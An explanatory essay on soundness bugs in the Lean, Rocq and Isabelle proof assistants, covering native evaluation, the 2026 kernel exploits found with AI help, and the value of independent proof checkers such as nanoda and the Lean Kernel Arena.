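The best case for relying on compiled code is `bv_decide`, a tactic that Lean (2024) introduced for statements about fixed-length sequences of bits, such as the contents of a processor's registers. The tactic turns the statement into a logical formula that has a solution only if the statement is false. An external program called a SAT solver then searches for a solution. If there is none, the solver produces a certificate, and compiled Lean code checks it, so nobody has to trust the solver. Böving says that certificates can be hundreds of megabytes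 or even gigabytes, far more than the kernel could comfortably process. `bv_decide` can handle the kind of problems that arise in LNSym, an Amazon Web Services project that verifies cryptographic routines written in ARM assembly.

Until 2026 the kernel itself took part in native evaluation. In a thread started by Rothgang (2025), in *Linter for native_decide*, Kyle Miller described the procedure:

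1. The tactic defined a true-or-false value, computed by a program that decides the proposition p.
2. It wrote a short proof of p from the axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool` and the claim that this value is true.
3. To check that claim, the kernel called out to Lean's evaluator, which ran the program and returned the answer.

The axiom is trivial in Lean's logic, because the function it mentions returns its input. But using it assumed that the running program would compute the same result as the definitions in the logic. That requires the compiler and runtime to be correct. It also requires trust in two annotations, `implemented_by` and `extern`, which tell the compiler to run different code in place of a function's definition, possibly code written in C. Lean's own library uses them for speed, but any user can add one, and Lean doesn't require a proof that the replacement agrees with the definition.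 Someone who replaces a function that returns false with one that returns true can use native evaluation to prove False. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, complained that accepting the axiom meant trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler".

Code written in good faith can also produce a contradiction. Irving (2025), in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, posted a small 64-bit calculation whose result is 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 in the logic but 1 in the compiled program. Together, the two results gave a proof of False. Böving fixed the compiler within five hours.

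*Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced a different design, which was released in Lean 4.29 on March 27 (Lean, 2026). The tactic now runs the program before the kernel is involved. If the answer is true, the tactic adds an axiom stating that this specific expression equals true, and the kernel treats it like any other axiom. For one test theorem, the list of axioms used to include `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`, as it would for any other native proof. It now includes `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`, and clicking on that name in the editor leads to the tactic that added it. A reader can see how many calculations in a proof must be trusted and where they are. The compiler still has to be right about each one, but a reader who doubts a particular result can look for an ordinary proof of it.

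### A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a very short Lean file that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the company found the underlying bug while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to try a new method of code review.

The bug was in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level function that cuts a slice out of a string. Asked for a one-byte slice at an astronomically large position, far past the end of the string, the function should return the empty string, and Lean's logical definition says that it does. The compiled version returned the entire original string. The route from there to Fermat was short:

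1. Take the text "a truly marvelous proof" and request a one-byte slice at such a position.
2. Ordinary evaluation follows the logical definition and proves that the slice is empty.
3. Native evaluation runs the compiled function and gets the whole text back, so `native_decide` adds an axiom from which it follows that the slice is "a truly marvelous proof".
4. Both results are about the same slice, so the empty string equals a string that isn't empty. That is a contradiction, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from it like anything else.

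Trail of Bits stressed that this was not a kernel soundness issue, since the false statement came in as an axiom. The blue check marks still appeared beside the theorem because they don't flag axioms of this kind. But `#print axioms` listed `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` next to the three standard axioms. That entry shows that the proof depended on compiled code, and under the new naming scheme it also identifies the false claim.

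Every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the bug. With huge slice limits, the function could also use memory the program had already released. A developer proposed a fix for the memory fault about 90 minutes after the report, and fixing the mismatch with the logic took five days. Lean (2026) lists both fixes in version 4.34, which came out on September 14. The mismatch also matters outside proofs by native evaluation, because a verified program that calls this function runs the compiled version.

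### Should anyone trust native evaluation?

Mathlib, the Lean community's main library of mathematics, bans native evaluation because its maintainers don't want to enlarge the trusted base. No automated check enforced the ban as of May 2025, when Rothgang proposed a tool to flag violations. Mathlib also runs an independent checker daily with a list of permitted axioms. Hanson (2026), in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*, noted that this check would still catch a proof by `native_decide`.

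The ban is a minor restriction for mathematicians. Carneiro told contributors to one mathematical project that they would basically never need to use `bv_decide`, and that kernel computation can do a lot if used well. Böving answered that industrial users work on problems with hundreds to millions of circuit nodes, which the kernel can't handle. Those users may be unable to get a proof without trusting the compiler.

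In the December 2025 discussion *Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025), Mirek Olšák argued that native evaluation should eventually become trusted. Olšák said that the kernel will never be as fast as compiled code, and that the reasons for distrusting native evaluation could in principle be removed. Someone could prove the compiler correct, and `native_decide` could track which unverified replacements a calculation used. Böving replied that the developers don't want a verified compiler, since they would have to repair its proofs whenever they changed it. He thought a separate, trustworthy computation engine was more realistic.

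Voss (2025) guessed in *Trusting native_decide* that verifying Lean's compiler might take tens of millions of dollars of labor. AI has probably made that estimate out of date, but Carneiro raised a difficulty that cheaper labor doesn't remove. Lean generates both the kernel's term and the compiled code from an earlier form of the definition, in separate steps, and doesn't store that form. The finished files therefore lack part of what is needed to show that the term and the code agree. Carneiro more modestly proposed allowing only approved replacements and tracking the axioms behind the rest.

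People can also use native evaluation in a draft proof and replace it later. GasStationManager, a pseudonymous contributor, noticed that AI systems such as Aristotle and Kimina Prover often used `native_decide` for small base cases, and wrote instructions for an AI agent to replace each use with an ordinary proof. The agent eventually succeeded on all the proofs GasStationManager tried, including Aristotle's solutions to problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Replacing native evaluation this way looks like the best policy for small calculations, because the finished theorem then doesn't depend on the compiler, but it won't help with a certificate of several gigabytes.

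### When the author may be dishonest

The list of axioms printed by `#print axioms` is a good guide for proofs written in good faith, but the command has had bugs. Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, used native evaluation to derive a contradiction from a program that read a random byte and so could return true on one run and false on the next. This worked about one time in four, and when it did, `#print axioms` reported that the proof used no axioms. The developers added the axiom `Lean.trustCompiler` so that the list would always show when a proof used native evaluation. The axiom first stated `False`, which implies any statement, and Carneiro soon remarked that "the robots have discovered that this axiom is very effective". The developers changed it to `True`. They later fixed another bug, in which the command missed axioms that only other axioms referred to, which could include `Lean.trustCompiler`.

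A dishonest author can mislead readers without such a bug, because `#print axioms` normally runs in the same Lean process that has just run the author's metaprograms. These metaprograms can bypass the kernel, which may leave no suspicious axiom to report, or change notation so that the statement no longer means what it appears to mean. In 2025 Carneiro built a proof of False that looked like an ordinary use of `bv_decide`. `#print axioms` listed the axiom that a reader would expect from that tactic, and inspecting the definitions revealed nothing odd, because the code had hidden its own tampering.

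The more specific names in Lean 4.29 don't solve this, since anyone can give a false axiom a name that looks like a native one. Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, the manual for a proof-checking tool, advises against approving native axioms by name pattern when the code is untrusted. Comparator is more robust because it looks for axioms in the exported proof, where the author's code can't interfere, and rejects any not on a fixed list. The Lean Language Reference recommends it for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

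## How have proof checkers come to accept false theorems?

When a false theorem comes from a bad axiom, `#print axioms` lists the axiom, so a careful reader can find it. A soundness bug in the kernel does not appear in that list. On July 25, 2026, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Collatz conjectured nearly a century ago that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's disproof, and according to *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), Lean reported that it used no axioms. The disproof also passed nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean.

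The disproof was invalid. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the bug behind it. De Moura says that the developers pushed a fix within an hour and that Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, then reviewed and improved it. Lean 4.32.2, released the same day, contained the fix.

### The argument the kernel skipped

Lean's kernel has to approve every inductive type before adding it to the environment, and some are harder to check than others. Here is a type of trees in which each node holds a list of smaller trees:

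```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

This type is nested because its definition uses `Tree` inside another inductive type, `List`. To check such a declaration, the kernel first removes the nesting by making an auxiliary copy of `List` whose elements have type `Tree`. A list of this kind is either empty or a tree followed by another such list. `Tree` and the copy are then two ordinary types that refer to each other, which the kernel can check directly.

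The method works only if checking the copy is as good as checking the original. For lists it is, since `Tree` appears in the copy as the type of the elements. But a type can have a phantom parameter, which is one that none of its constructors' fields mention. A type for measurements labeled with a unit is an example:

```
structure Measured (unit : String) (α : Type) where
  value : α
```

The type has a single field, `value`, which doesn't use `unit`. If a nested declaration contains `Measured "cm" Tree`, the kernel's copy has a field of type `Tree` and omits "cm". `Measured 7 Tree` would produce the same copy, even though it is invalid because 7 is not a string. The kernel never type-checked the omitted argument, so it would have accepted the invalid version too. Other parts of the kernel rely on expressions having passed the type checker, so someone could use a suitably chosen bad argument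 to prove False. The fix makes the kernel type-check these arguments.

Nobody would have run into this bug by accident, because the elaborator checks phantom arguments and would have given an error for `Measured 7 Tree`. To exploit the bug, someone had to write a metaprogram that sent the declaration straight to the kernel.

Brossard used the same bug to forge a proof of 0 = 1, and Lean's kernel accepted the proof again on replay. Lean (2026) warned in the notes for version 4.32.2 that the exploit worked even through Comparator. The bad argument was part of the declaration, so it was exported too.

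### How one proof got past two checkers

Nanoda type-checked phantom arguments, so it did not have this bug. But until a week before Gopinathan's report, it had an unrelated bug in how it checked projections.

In Lean's core language, a projection consists of the name of a structure, the number of the field to read, and the value to read it from. A checker should confirm that the value belongs to the named structure, because otherwise a proof could treat the contents of one type as the contents of another. The old nanoda did not check the name. Jeremy Chen had reported this flaw, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug came to light, but an earlier version had accepted the Collatz proof.

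The proof combined the two bugs by putting a faulty projection in the phantom position. Lean's kernel did not check that position, and nanoda checked it but failed to detect the fault. De Moura therefore attributes the projection bug to nanoda and the phantom bug to Lean. However, *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists both missing checks as faults of Lean's kernel. Lean's developers did harden Lean's handling of the name in projections soon afterward.

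A proof exploited a bug in each checker within days of one of the bugs being fixed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available, which would make similar discoveries around the same time unsurprising. The other bugs found that summer fit Breitner's explanation well.

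### Lean's other kernel bugs of 2026

Earlier, in January, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) had presented a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that used a metaprogram to give the kernel a corrupted number. The kernel's arithmetic assumes that any natural number in memory is valid. It therefore calculated that the corrupted number was neither greater than a certain bound nor less than or equal to it, which is a contradiction.

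Another bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, came six days before the Collatz fix. It concerned opaque declarations, which are definitions that the kernel does not unfold. Their bodies must not contain free variables. A free variable stands for something assumed temporarily, such as the h in "suppose h is a proof of p", and has no meaning outside the scope of that assumption. The kernel checked ordinary definitions and theorems for free variables, but OSV's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, explains that the kernel did not check opaque declarations for them. An opaque definition could therefore keep using an assumption that nobody had proved.

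Lean (2026) played down this bug in the notes for version 4.32.1, because it only worked if the malicious metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel, and such a metaprogram already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator was not affected. The notes for version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026) also distinguished bugs that need access to the kernel's process from bugs that still work after the proof is exported. The second kind is more serious, because exporting the proof is supposed to protect a recipient who distrusts its author.

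After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search for more bugs with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. Further reports from Selsam led to version 4.33.1. In its notes, the developers urged everyone on an earlier version to upgrade (Lean, 2026). The table covers the soundness bugs described in these four sets of notes.

| Fixed in | What went unchecked or wrong | Found by | Survived export? | Other checkers |
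|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, July 22 | Free variables in opaque declarations | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Not specified |
| 4.32.2, July 28 | Phantom arguments in nested types | Kumar, with AI assistance | Yes | lean4lean shared it; nanoda did not |
| 4.33.0, August 10 | Universe levels that can turn out to be Prop, the universe of propositions | Selsam, with OpenAI's AI | Yes | nanoda caught it |
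| 4.33.0 | Names that clash with the kernel's own names for auxiliary types | Selsam, with OpenAI's AI | No | nanoda caught it |
| 4.33.0 | A fault in the module system | Selsam, with OpenAI's AI | No | nanoda caught it |
| 4.33.0 | More free variables (a possible soundness bug) | Selsam, with OpenAI's AI | No | nanoda caught it |
| 4.33.1, August 21 | Whether a term is a proposition, when the calculation of its type gets stuck | Selsam, with OpenAI's AI | Yes | nanoda shared it; lean4lean probably did not |
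| 4.33.1 | Answers about equality that depended on earlier questions | Selsam, with OpenAI's AI | Not specified | nanoda caught it |
| 4.33.1 | Overflow in the runtime's count of references to an object | Selsam, with OpenAI's AI | Not specified | nanoda was unaffected |

The three bugs fixed in 4.33.1 went wrong in quite different ways.

One bug in Lean's kernel involved proof irrelevance, the principle that all proofs of a proposition are equal. This principle is safe only if nobody can extract data from a proof. For example, one proof that a prime number exists might use 3 and another might use 5. If a projection could extract the number, equal proofs would have to give equal numbers, so 3 would equal 5. Lean's kernel therefore forbids such projections, so it has to check whether a given term is a proposition. It did this by computing the term's type, but if the computation got stuck before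 reaching a clear result, the kernel treated the term as not being a proposition, when it should have rejected it. A term that was in fact used as a proposition could then get around this restriction. Nanoda also accepted the resulting proof of False, so running both checkers would not have caught the error.

The equality bug is subtler, because the kernel never judged two expressions equal when they weren't. However, it sometimes fails to recognize that two expressions are equal. It may find that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to find that a equals c. To save time, the kernel kept all expressions it had found equal in one group. It therefore failed to equate a and c if it compared them first, but accepted them as equal if it had already compared a with b and b with c, which put all three in one group. A crafted input exploited this dependence on order to obtain a recursor whose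 type did not match its computation rule, and derived False from the mismatch. The developers replaced the groups with a record of which pairs the kernel had compared.

The last of the three was in Lean's runtime, which keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object in memory and releases the object when the count falls to zero. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a proof could create so many references that the count wrapped around. The runtime could then release an object that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could exploit the corrupted memory to prove False, even if the kernel's logical rules were correct.

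Supporting code other than the runtime can also fail. Lean's kernel relies on GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, and versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can produce unsound results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2. The developers now require 6.3.0, and they limit each number the kernel calculates with to 128 MB, so that proofs can't easily make GMP handle numbers of a size that few people have tested.

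Version 4.33.1 also made the kernel check the recursors it generates for inductive types. Previously the kernel added these to the environment without checking them, on the assumption that its own code had built them correctly. The new check would have caught the mismatched recursor from the equality bug even if nobody had known about the bug.

### Rocq's termination checker

Lean's bugs mostly required a metaprogram to build something that the elaborator would have refused, but a user could have triggered several of Rocq's recent bugs with ordinary definitions. The main source of trouble has been the guard checker, the part of Rocq's kernel that tests whether recursive functions terminate. Rocq's changelog lists three inconsistencies that developers removed from the guard checker in version 9.1 (September 2025) and another repair to it in version 9.2 (March 2026).

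Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026) describes a bug of this type that had been in Rocq since version 8.20 and was gone in 9.2. The guard checker allows a recursive function to call itself only on a piece of its argument. Suppose a function F receives n, and k is a piece of n, so F may call itself on k. Inside F, the user defines two helper functions, f and g, which also take k as an argument. If the helpers always pass k on unchanged, they can safely call F on it too. To test whether k stayed unchanged, Rocq checked calls from f to f and from g to g, but not calls between the two. If f called only g and g called only f, Rocq had no calls to check and treated k as unchanged. But k could grow with each call between the helpers, until F was calling itself on something no smaller than n.

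Such a function never finishes. It also yields a number x for which x = x + 1, which gives a proof of False. The proof needs no axioms, plugins or unsafe settings, and `Print Assumptions`, Rocq's equivalent of `#print axioms`, reports no problem.

Two related bugs also let a function call itself on a value that is not a smaller part of its argument. In NVD's *CVE-2026-72705*, a recursive function passes itself to a second recursive function, which applies it to such a value. The guard checker followed these calls through plain definitions but not through another recursive function. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* concerns functions that use an equality between two types to convert their argument. The conversion can alter the record of which parts count as smaller, and the checker did not recheck the record. This bug was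 still present in version 9.2. VulnCheck credits Yann Leray, who had also repaired earlier guard bugs, and Brossard.

A fourth bug involved Rocq's universe check rather than termination. Users can switch this check off, and `Print Assumptions` is supposed to reveal that they did. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* reports that the check could remain off after the user closed the module that had disabled it. The user could then carry out Hurkens' paradox, a standard derivation of False in type theories without proper universe levels. Rocq reported the result as free of assumptions, and a query of the setting would have shown universe checking as on. The entry listed no fix.

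### Twenty years of critical bugs in Coq

Only the pace of this is new. The developers of Rocq (formerly Coq) have long kept a public list of its critical bugs, *critical-bugs.md*, which goes back to version 8.0, released in 2004. By version 8.20, twenty years later, it listed 49 fixed bugs, six unfixed ones, and one that probably could not have been exploited. Few projects document their failures this thoroughly, so the length of the list reflects the developers' honesty as much as the quality of the code.

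Nineteen of the 49 fixed bugs, by far the largest group, were in what the list calls conversion machines. This is the code that decides whether two expressions are equal, including the fast evaluators that compile them first. In one of these bugs, Rocq could translate two different names into the same OCaml name, which led it to treat True and False as identical. Another confused constructors when a type had more than about 255 of them. A programmer used this second bug to make *A proof of false in Coq*, an installable package that gave users a contradiction. Its description says that "political turmoil" led to its removal from the official collection.

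These entries support the case for a small kernel better than arguments about bugs per line do. Developers added the fast evaluators so that proofs by calculation would finish in reasonable time, then spent years correcting them. HOL Light's kernel has no such evaluators.

A bug in Coq's module system probably entered in version 7.4 and remained until 8.15, almost two decades later. Coq's separate checking program, coqchk, would have caught it, but most people don't run coqchk on everything they prove. When Enrico Tassi ran it on the Mathematical Components library, it exposed another bug, in which Coq failed to save certain universe constraints in its compiled files. Here a second checker caught an error that the main one had missed. Paulson said in July 2026 that he knew of no such case, but he may not have counted coqchk as independent, since it comes from the same developers as Coq.

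Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, as Paulson acknowledged in his post on the Collatz case, adding that "a new and monstrous bug" might turn up tomorrow. PVS, a proof assistant used at NASA, has also had soundness bugs. It has no small kernel to check the results of its powerful automatic procedures, so users have to trust those procedures.

### When the rules themselves are wrong

In all the Lean bugs above, the program implemented its logic incorrectly, and a second, correct implementation would have rejected the false proof. Sometimes, though, the program works as intended but its design is inconsistent.

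Isabelle provides a neat example, which Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described in 2015. Isabelle lets users declare a constant first and define it later. Older versions accepted the following sequence:

1. Declare a constant c that is either true or false, without saying which.
2. Define a type T whose members are True and c. If c is true, T has one member. If c is false, it has two.
3. Define c to mean "T has at least two different members".

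Isabelle once accepted two definitions that together produce a contradiction. The type T contains the values true and c, and c is defined to be true exactly when T has more than one member. If c is true, T has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, T has two members, so c is true. Isabelle checked for circular definitions, but the check missed circularity that involved a type definition. Every inference rule in the kernel was correct. The repair was a stricter rule about which definitions are allowed, and Kunčar and Popescu proved that it keeps the system consistent.

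Coq's list has a few similar entries under conflicts with axioms. In one, the then-current guard condition contradicted propositional extensionality, which Lean adopts as `propext` without trouble. The axiom was reasonable and the guard condition had seemed reasonable, but nobody had shown that they were consistent with each other.

If a program fails to follow its logic, a second checker may expose the error, and adding the missing test rarely breaks proofs written in good faith. If the logic itself is at fault, every checker that implements it correctly will accept the same contradiction, and changing the rules may invalidate good-faith proofs. Only a mathematical argument about the rules, like the consistency result for Lean, protects against this kind of error.

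When the guard checker accepts a function it should have rejected, it is hard to say whether the code has a bug or the rule was wrong, because a precise statement of the rule may be difficult to find. The checker has to reject every function that might run forever, yet accept as many useful functions as possible. It can't do both perfectly, since no algorithm can decide in general whether a program terminates, so developers have extended the accepted patterns case by case.

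### Do these bugs matter in practice?

Paulson thinks soundness bugs have had little practical effect, and this seems right for most of the history of proof assistants. Someone who is honestly trying to prove a theorem has no reason to define a function through two helpers that call only each other while increasing an argument. Coq's developers rate one of their bugs as unlikely to be hit by chance and several others as low risk. They left a bug in the fast evaluator open from version 8.1 onward because triggering it takes an enormous number of arguments or definitions. According to the notes for Lean 4.34, the latest bugs matter for proofs from an untrusted source, but not for people who only check their own code.

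Coq's developers thought that users could have relied on the missing universe constraints by mistake, and they rated a bug in the module system as high risk for anyone who used a certain feature. Still, such bugs have usually caused only a few hours of embarrassment and a new release. Users who upgrade to a fixed kernel have to recheck their libraries anyway, and any theorem that depended on the bug would then fail.

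Brossard took the Collatz bug much more seriously and rated its severity as high. He noted that standards for aircraft software, cars and security products allow formal proofs as evidence of correctness. If a supplier had used Lean for such a proof, he argued, nobody could rely on it until someone had rechecked it with a repaired kernel. He was right, but rechecking a stored proof takes far less work than writing one. His advisory also wrongly stated that no stable release contained the fix, although Lean 4.32.2 had come out with it five days earlier. The databases that now list these bugs as security vulnerabilities mostly rate them as medium.

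Finding and exploiting a soundness bug now takes less effort. It used to require a specialist who knew the kernel's code and had a reason to attack it. Between July 22 and August 21, 2026, Lean fixed eight soundness bugs in its kernel and the code around it, plus one possible bug, and AI had helped find all of them. Coq's list averages two or three a year. The comparison is rough, because the two projects may count differently and OpenAI was searching Lean deliberately, but a gap this large is hard to explain by differences in counting alone. AI can also exploit the bugs. After Selsam reported the equality bug, an OpenAI agent produced two distinct proofs of False from it. AI also helped find the string bug behind Trail of Bits' "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

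The same tools also help defenders. Selsam's reports led to repairs before anyone is known to have misused the bugs, and each repair will last as long as its tests remain in place. Over time this should leave fewer bugs to find, but de Moura said "This is going to keep happening" when he commented on the Collatz report.

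## What does a second, independent checker add?

Carneiro lists three defenses against soundness bugs: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. Lean has a large test suite, but tests mostly catch common faults. Soundness bugs are rare and tend to be in places nobody tested because the developer never thought of the problem. Someone who writes a second checker from scratch may think of it, or at least make different mistakes.

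Lean 3 had several external checkers, separate programs that recheck exported proof terms. They did not work with Lean 4, which was almost a complete rewrite. Carneiro's lean4lean, presented in 2024, was the first complete alternative to Lean 4's official kernel.

### How a proof leaves Lean

A program called lean4export writes a theorem's proof term to a file, along with every definition, axiom and earlier theorem the proof depends on. The file uses JSON, a common text format for data. Each node of each expression gets its own entry, and the entries refer to one another by number, which takes a lot of space. In Lean, a single `rfl` proves that n + (m + 1) equals (n + m) + 1, but James Hanson reported in *Lean Kernel Arena*, a thread started by Breitner (2026), that the exported version is 572 lines long.

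The external checker then works without the rest of Lean:

1. It reads the file and rebuilds the expressions in its own data structures.
2. It goes through the declarations in order. For a theorem, it computes the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement.
3. For an inductive type, it checks the constructors and the recursor.
4. It reports the verdict. Some checkers also list the axioms and print the statement.

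This process uses no elaborator and runs none of the proof author's metaprograms. *Export format*, a chapter of the online book *Type Checking in Lean 4*, explains that the exporter doesn't need to be trusted either. If lean4export wrote out a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 instead of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the checker would accept it but also print 2 + 2 = 4, and the reader would notice.

The book adds that a checker can leave out part of the kernel, the checks on inductive types, because the file contains enough information to do without them. Such a checker accepts the recursors in the file without checking them. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a newer checker, written in Rust, that works out the recursors' computation rules itself instead of trusting the ones in the file.

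### Nanoda and lean4lean

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda, an independent checker, in Rust. It checks Mathlib in about half the time the official kernel takes. Bailey explains that nanoda can use simpler data structures because it only does this one job.

Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean, partly so that users could see how a kernel works and partly so that someone could prove theorems about it. Its code closely follows the official C++ kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it probably shares some of the kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". The Lean Language Reference calls it "developed independently", which is fair if that refers to who maintains the program, but misleading about where the algorithm came from.

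The bugs of summer 2026 show why a checker's independence matters. Lean4lean handled phantom arguments with the same gap as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported that code from the kernel. Lean4lean also runs on Lean's runtime, so a fault there can affect both programs. The overflow in the runtime's reference count could not affect nanoda, which doesn't use that runtime.

Nanoda therefore looks like the better second checker, but it did not always do better than lean4lean. It accepted the false proof that exploited a stuck type calculation, while the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* reports that lean4lean probably did not have this bug. Even a port differs from the original in some details. Each of that summer's soundness bugs for which Lean's developers published results on other checkers was apparently absent from the current version of nanoda, lean4lean, or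 both.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

In January 2026 Breitner opened the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs checkers on a common set of exported proofs. It had five checkers in February and 36 entries by the end of November. Some are written in unlikely languages, such as COBOL, the typesetting language TeX, and the blockchain contract language Solidity.

The tests include 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject, 150 valid ones that it should accept, and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. Many tests are tiny and exercise one feature each, while others reproduce past exploits. The valid proofs include whole libraries, the largest of which is Mathlib. The Arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. A checker may decline a test, for example because it lacks a feature. Crashes and timeouts also count as declining.

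| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Tests declined | Time on Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 minutes |
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63 seconds |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | 0 | 7 | 0 | 40.3 minutes |
| overfull | TeX | 0 | 0 | 67 | Did not finish |
| lazylean | C++ | 3 | 1 | 4 | Did not finish |
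| nanoclo-fortran | Fortran | 6 | 0 | 2 | Crashed |

The table leaves out the corner cases, and its times are estimated from the number of instructions executed. Of all 36 entries, eleven, including two versions of the official kernel, got every test with an expected answer right. Nine accepted at least one invalid proof.

A high score shows that a checker avoids the mistakes people already know about. Breitner also entered a deliberately simple kernel of his own, which he said probably had holes. He promised a drink to anyone who found one, since each hole would show that the Arena was missing a test.

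An additional checker can expose an error that the others missed, but it can also raise a false alarm, as the column for rejected valid proofs shows. Lean4lean rejects a large proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations that the official kernel and nanoda both accept. Someone who requires every checker to agree would have to reject this proof or find out which checker is wrong.

When checkers disagree, it can be hard to decide which is right, because Lean has no complete written specification. The first version of the Arena marked nanoda down for accepting a "theorem" whose statement was not a proposition. Breitner agreed that nobody could use this to prove False, but he still thought checkers should behave alike, since the official kernel was almost the only specification they had. Bailey added a check for this. By February, writing tests for the Arena had exposed faults in both nanoda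 and lean4lean.

### The "lake check" command

Until recently, anyone who wanted a second check had to find and install an external checker and keep it up to date. Keeping it up to date mattered in the Collatz case, where the version of nanoda that accepted the proof was a week old. Lean's developers now track nanoda's updates daily for Comparator, and the online version of Comparator runs nanoda by default.

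Lean 4.35 added a simpler route through Lake, Lean's build tool. As de Moura describes it, `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel, in a stripped-down program separate from the rest of Lean. All of this runs in a sandbox. The `--paranoid` option also runs four other kernels now bundled with Lean: nanoda, lean4lean, and the verified kernels con-leche and con-ron. It then reruns the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator, which is designed to stop the program if memory becomes corrupted rather than let it give a wrong answer.

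This command is for people rechecking their own projects. Someone who receives a proof from a stranger also needs to know that it proves the right theorem. Comparator is meant for that case, and it also has a `--paranoid` option.

### Has a second checker ever caught an error?

In July 2026 Paulson knew of no error that an independent checker had caught after the kernel missed it. De Moura has cited a bug from 2022 in the kernel's arithmetic on large numbers, saying that nanoda rejected the bad proof. This example is hard to assess because Carneiro's 2024 paper still described nanoda as forthcoming. An early version may have rejected the proof, or someone may have run nanoda on it later.

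The bugs of August 2026 are better evidence. On August 1, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all of the further kernel bugs that OpenAI's AI had found by then. The four sets of release notes from that summer list nine faults, one of which was only possibly a soundness bug. Nanoda caught or was free of seven of them and shared one. The notes don't cover nanoda for the remaining one.

The count of seven out of nine overstates what nanoda adds, because exporting the proof and replaying it through the official kernel alone would have stopped several of these bugs. Three are known to have survived export. Nanoda caught the one about universe levels. It did not have the phantom-argument bug, but an older version still accepted the Collatz proof because of a different bug. Nanoda also had the third bug.

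Paulson's statement is more accurate as a remark about how people discover bugs. In the Lean cases, a person or an AI found the fault before nanoda produced its results. The closest thing to a counterexample is the Coq bug that coqchk exposed.

A second checker can be useful without discovering a bug. If a dishonest author had submitted a proof exploiting the universe-level bug in June, before anyone knew about it, a recipient who ran only the official kernel would probably have accepted it. A recipient who also ran nanoda would have seen the proof rejected and investigated. The evidence from that August suggests that a second checker usually works when the first one fails.

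### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 bad proofs. If their faults are independent, both accept the same bad proof once in a million times (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But suppose that a tenth of each checker's wrong acceptances come from faults they share. Those faults let 1 in 10,000 bad proofs past both checkers (1/10 × 1/1,000), and the unshared faults add less than one in a million. The second checker then makes wrong acceptances ten times rarer, rather than the thousand times expected from independence. A third checker with the same shared faults would hardly improve on 1 in 10,000.

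In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Engineers then hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority answer. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities, working separately, write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 test cases, they ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with a reference program's.

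Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together in two cases. Given each program's failure rate, independent failures would have produced only about 130 cases where two or more failed. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made mistakes on the same parts.

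The factor of ten doesn't carry over to Lean, because the students' program was not a proof checker and random inputs are not much like forged proofs. The reason for the shared failures probably does carry over, since nested inductive types and projections are difficult for everyone who implements them. Where Lean's rules are unclear, checker developers also look at what the official kernel does, which is a source of common error that the students lacked.

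### When someone searches for a common fault

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an average over bad proofs that arise by accident, but an attacker can choose which bad proof to submit. The code of Lean's main checkers is public, so the attacker can run all of them beforehand and submit only a proof that they all accept. If such a proof exists and the attacker finds it, the attack works every time, however rare such proofs are among bad proofs. Lean's kernel and nanoda once both had the bug involving stuck type calculations, and during that time anyone who knew of it could fool both.

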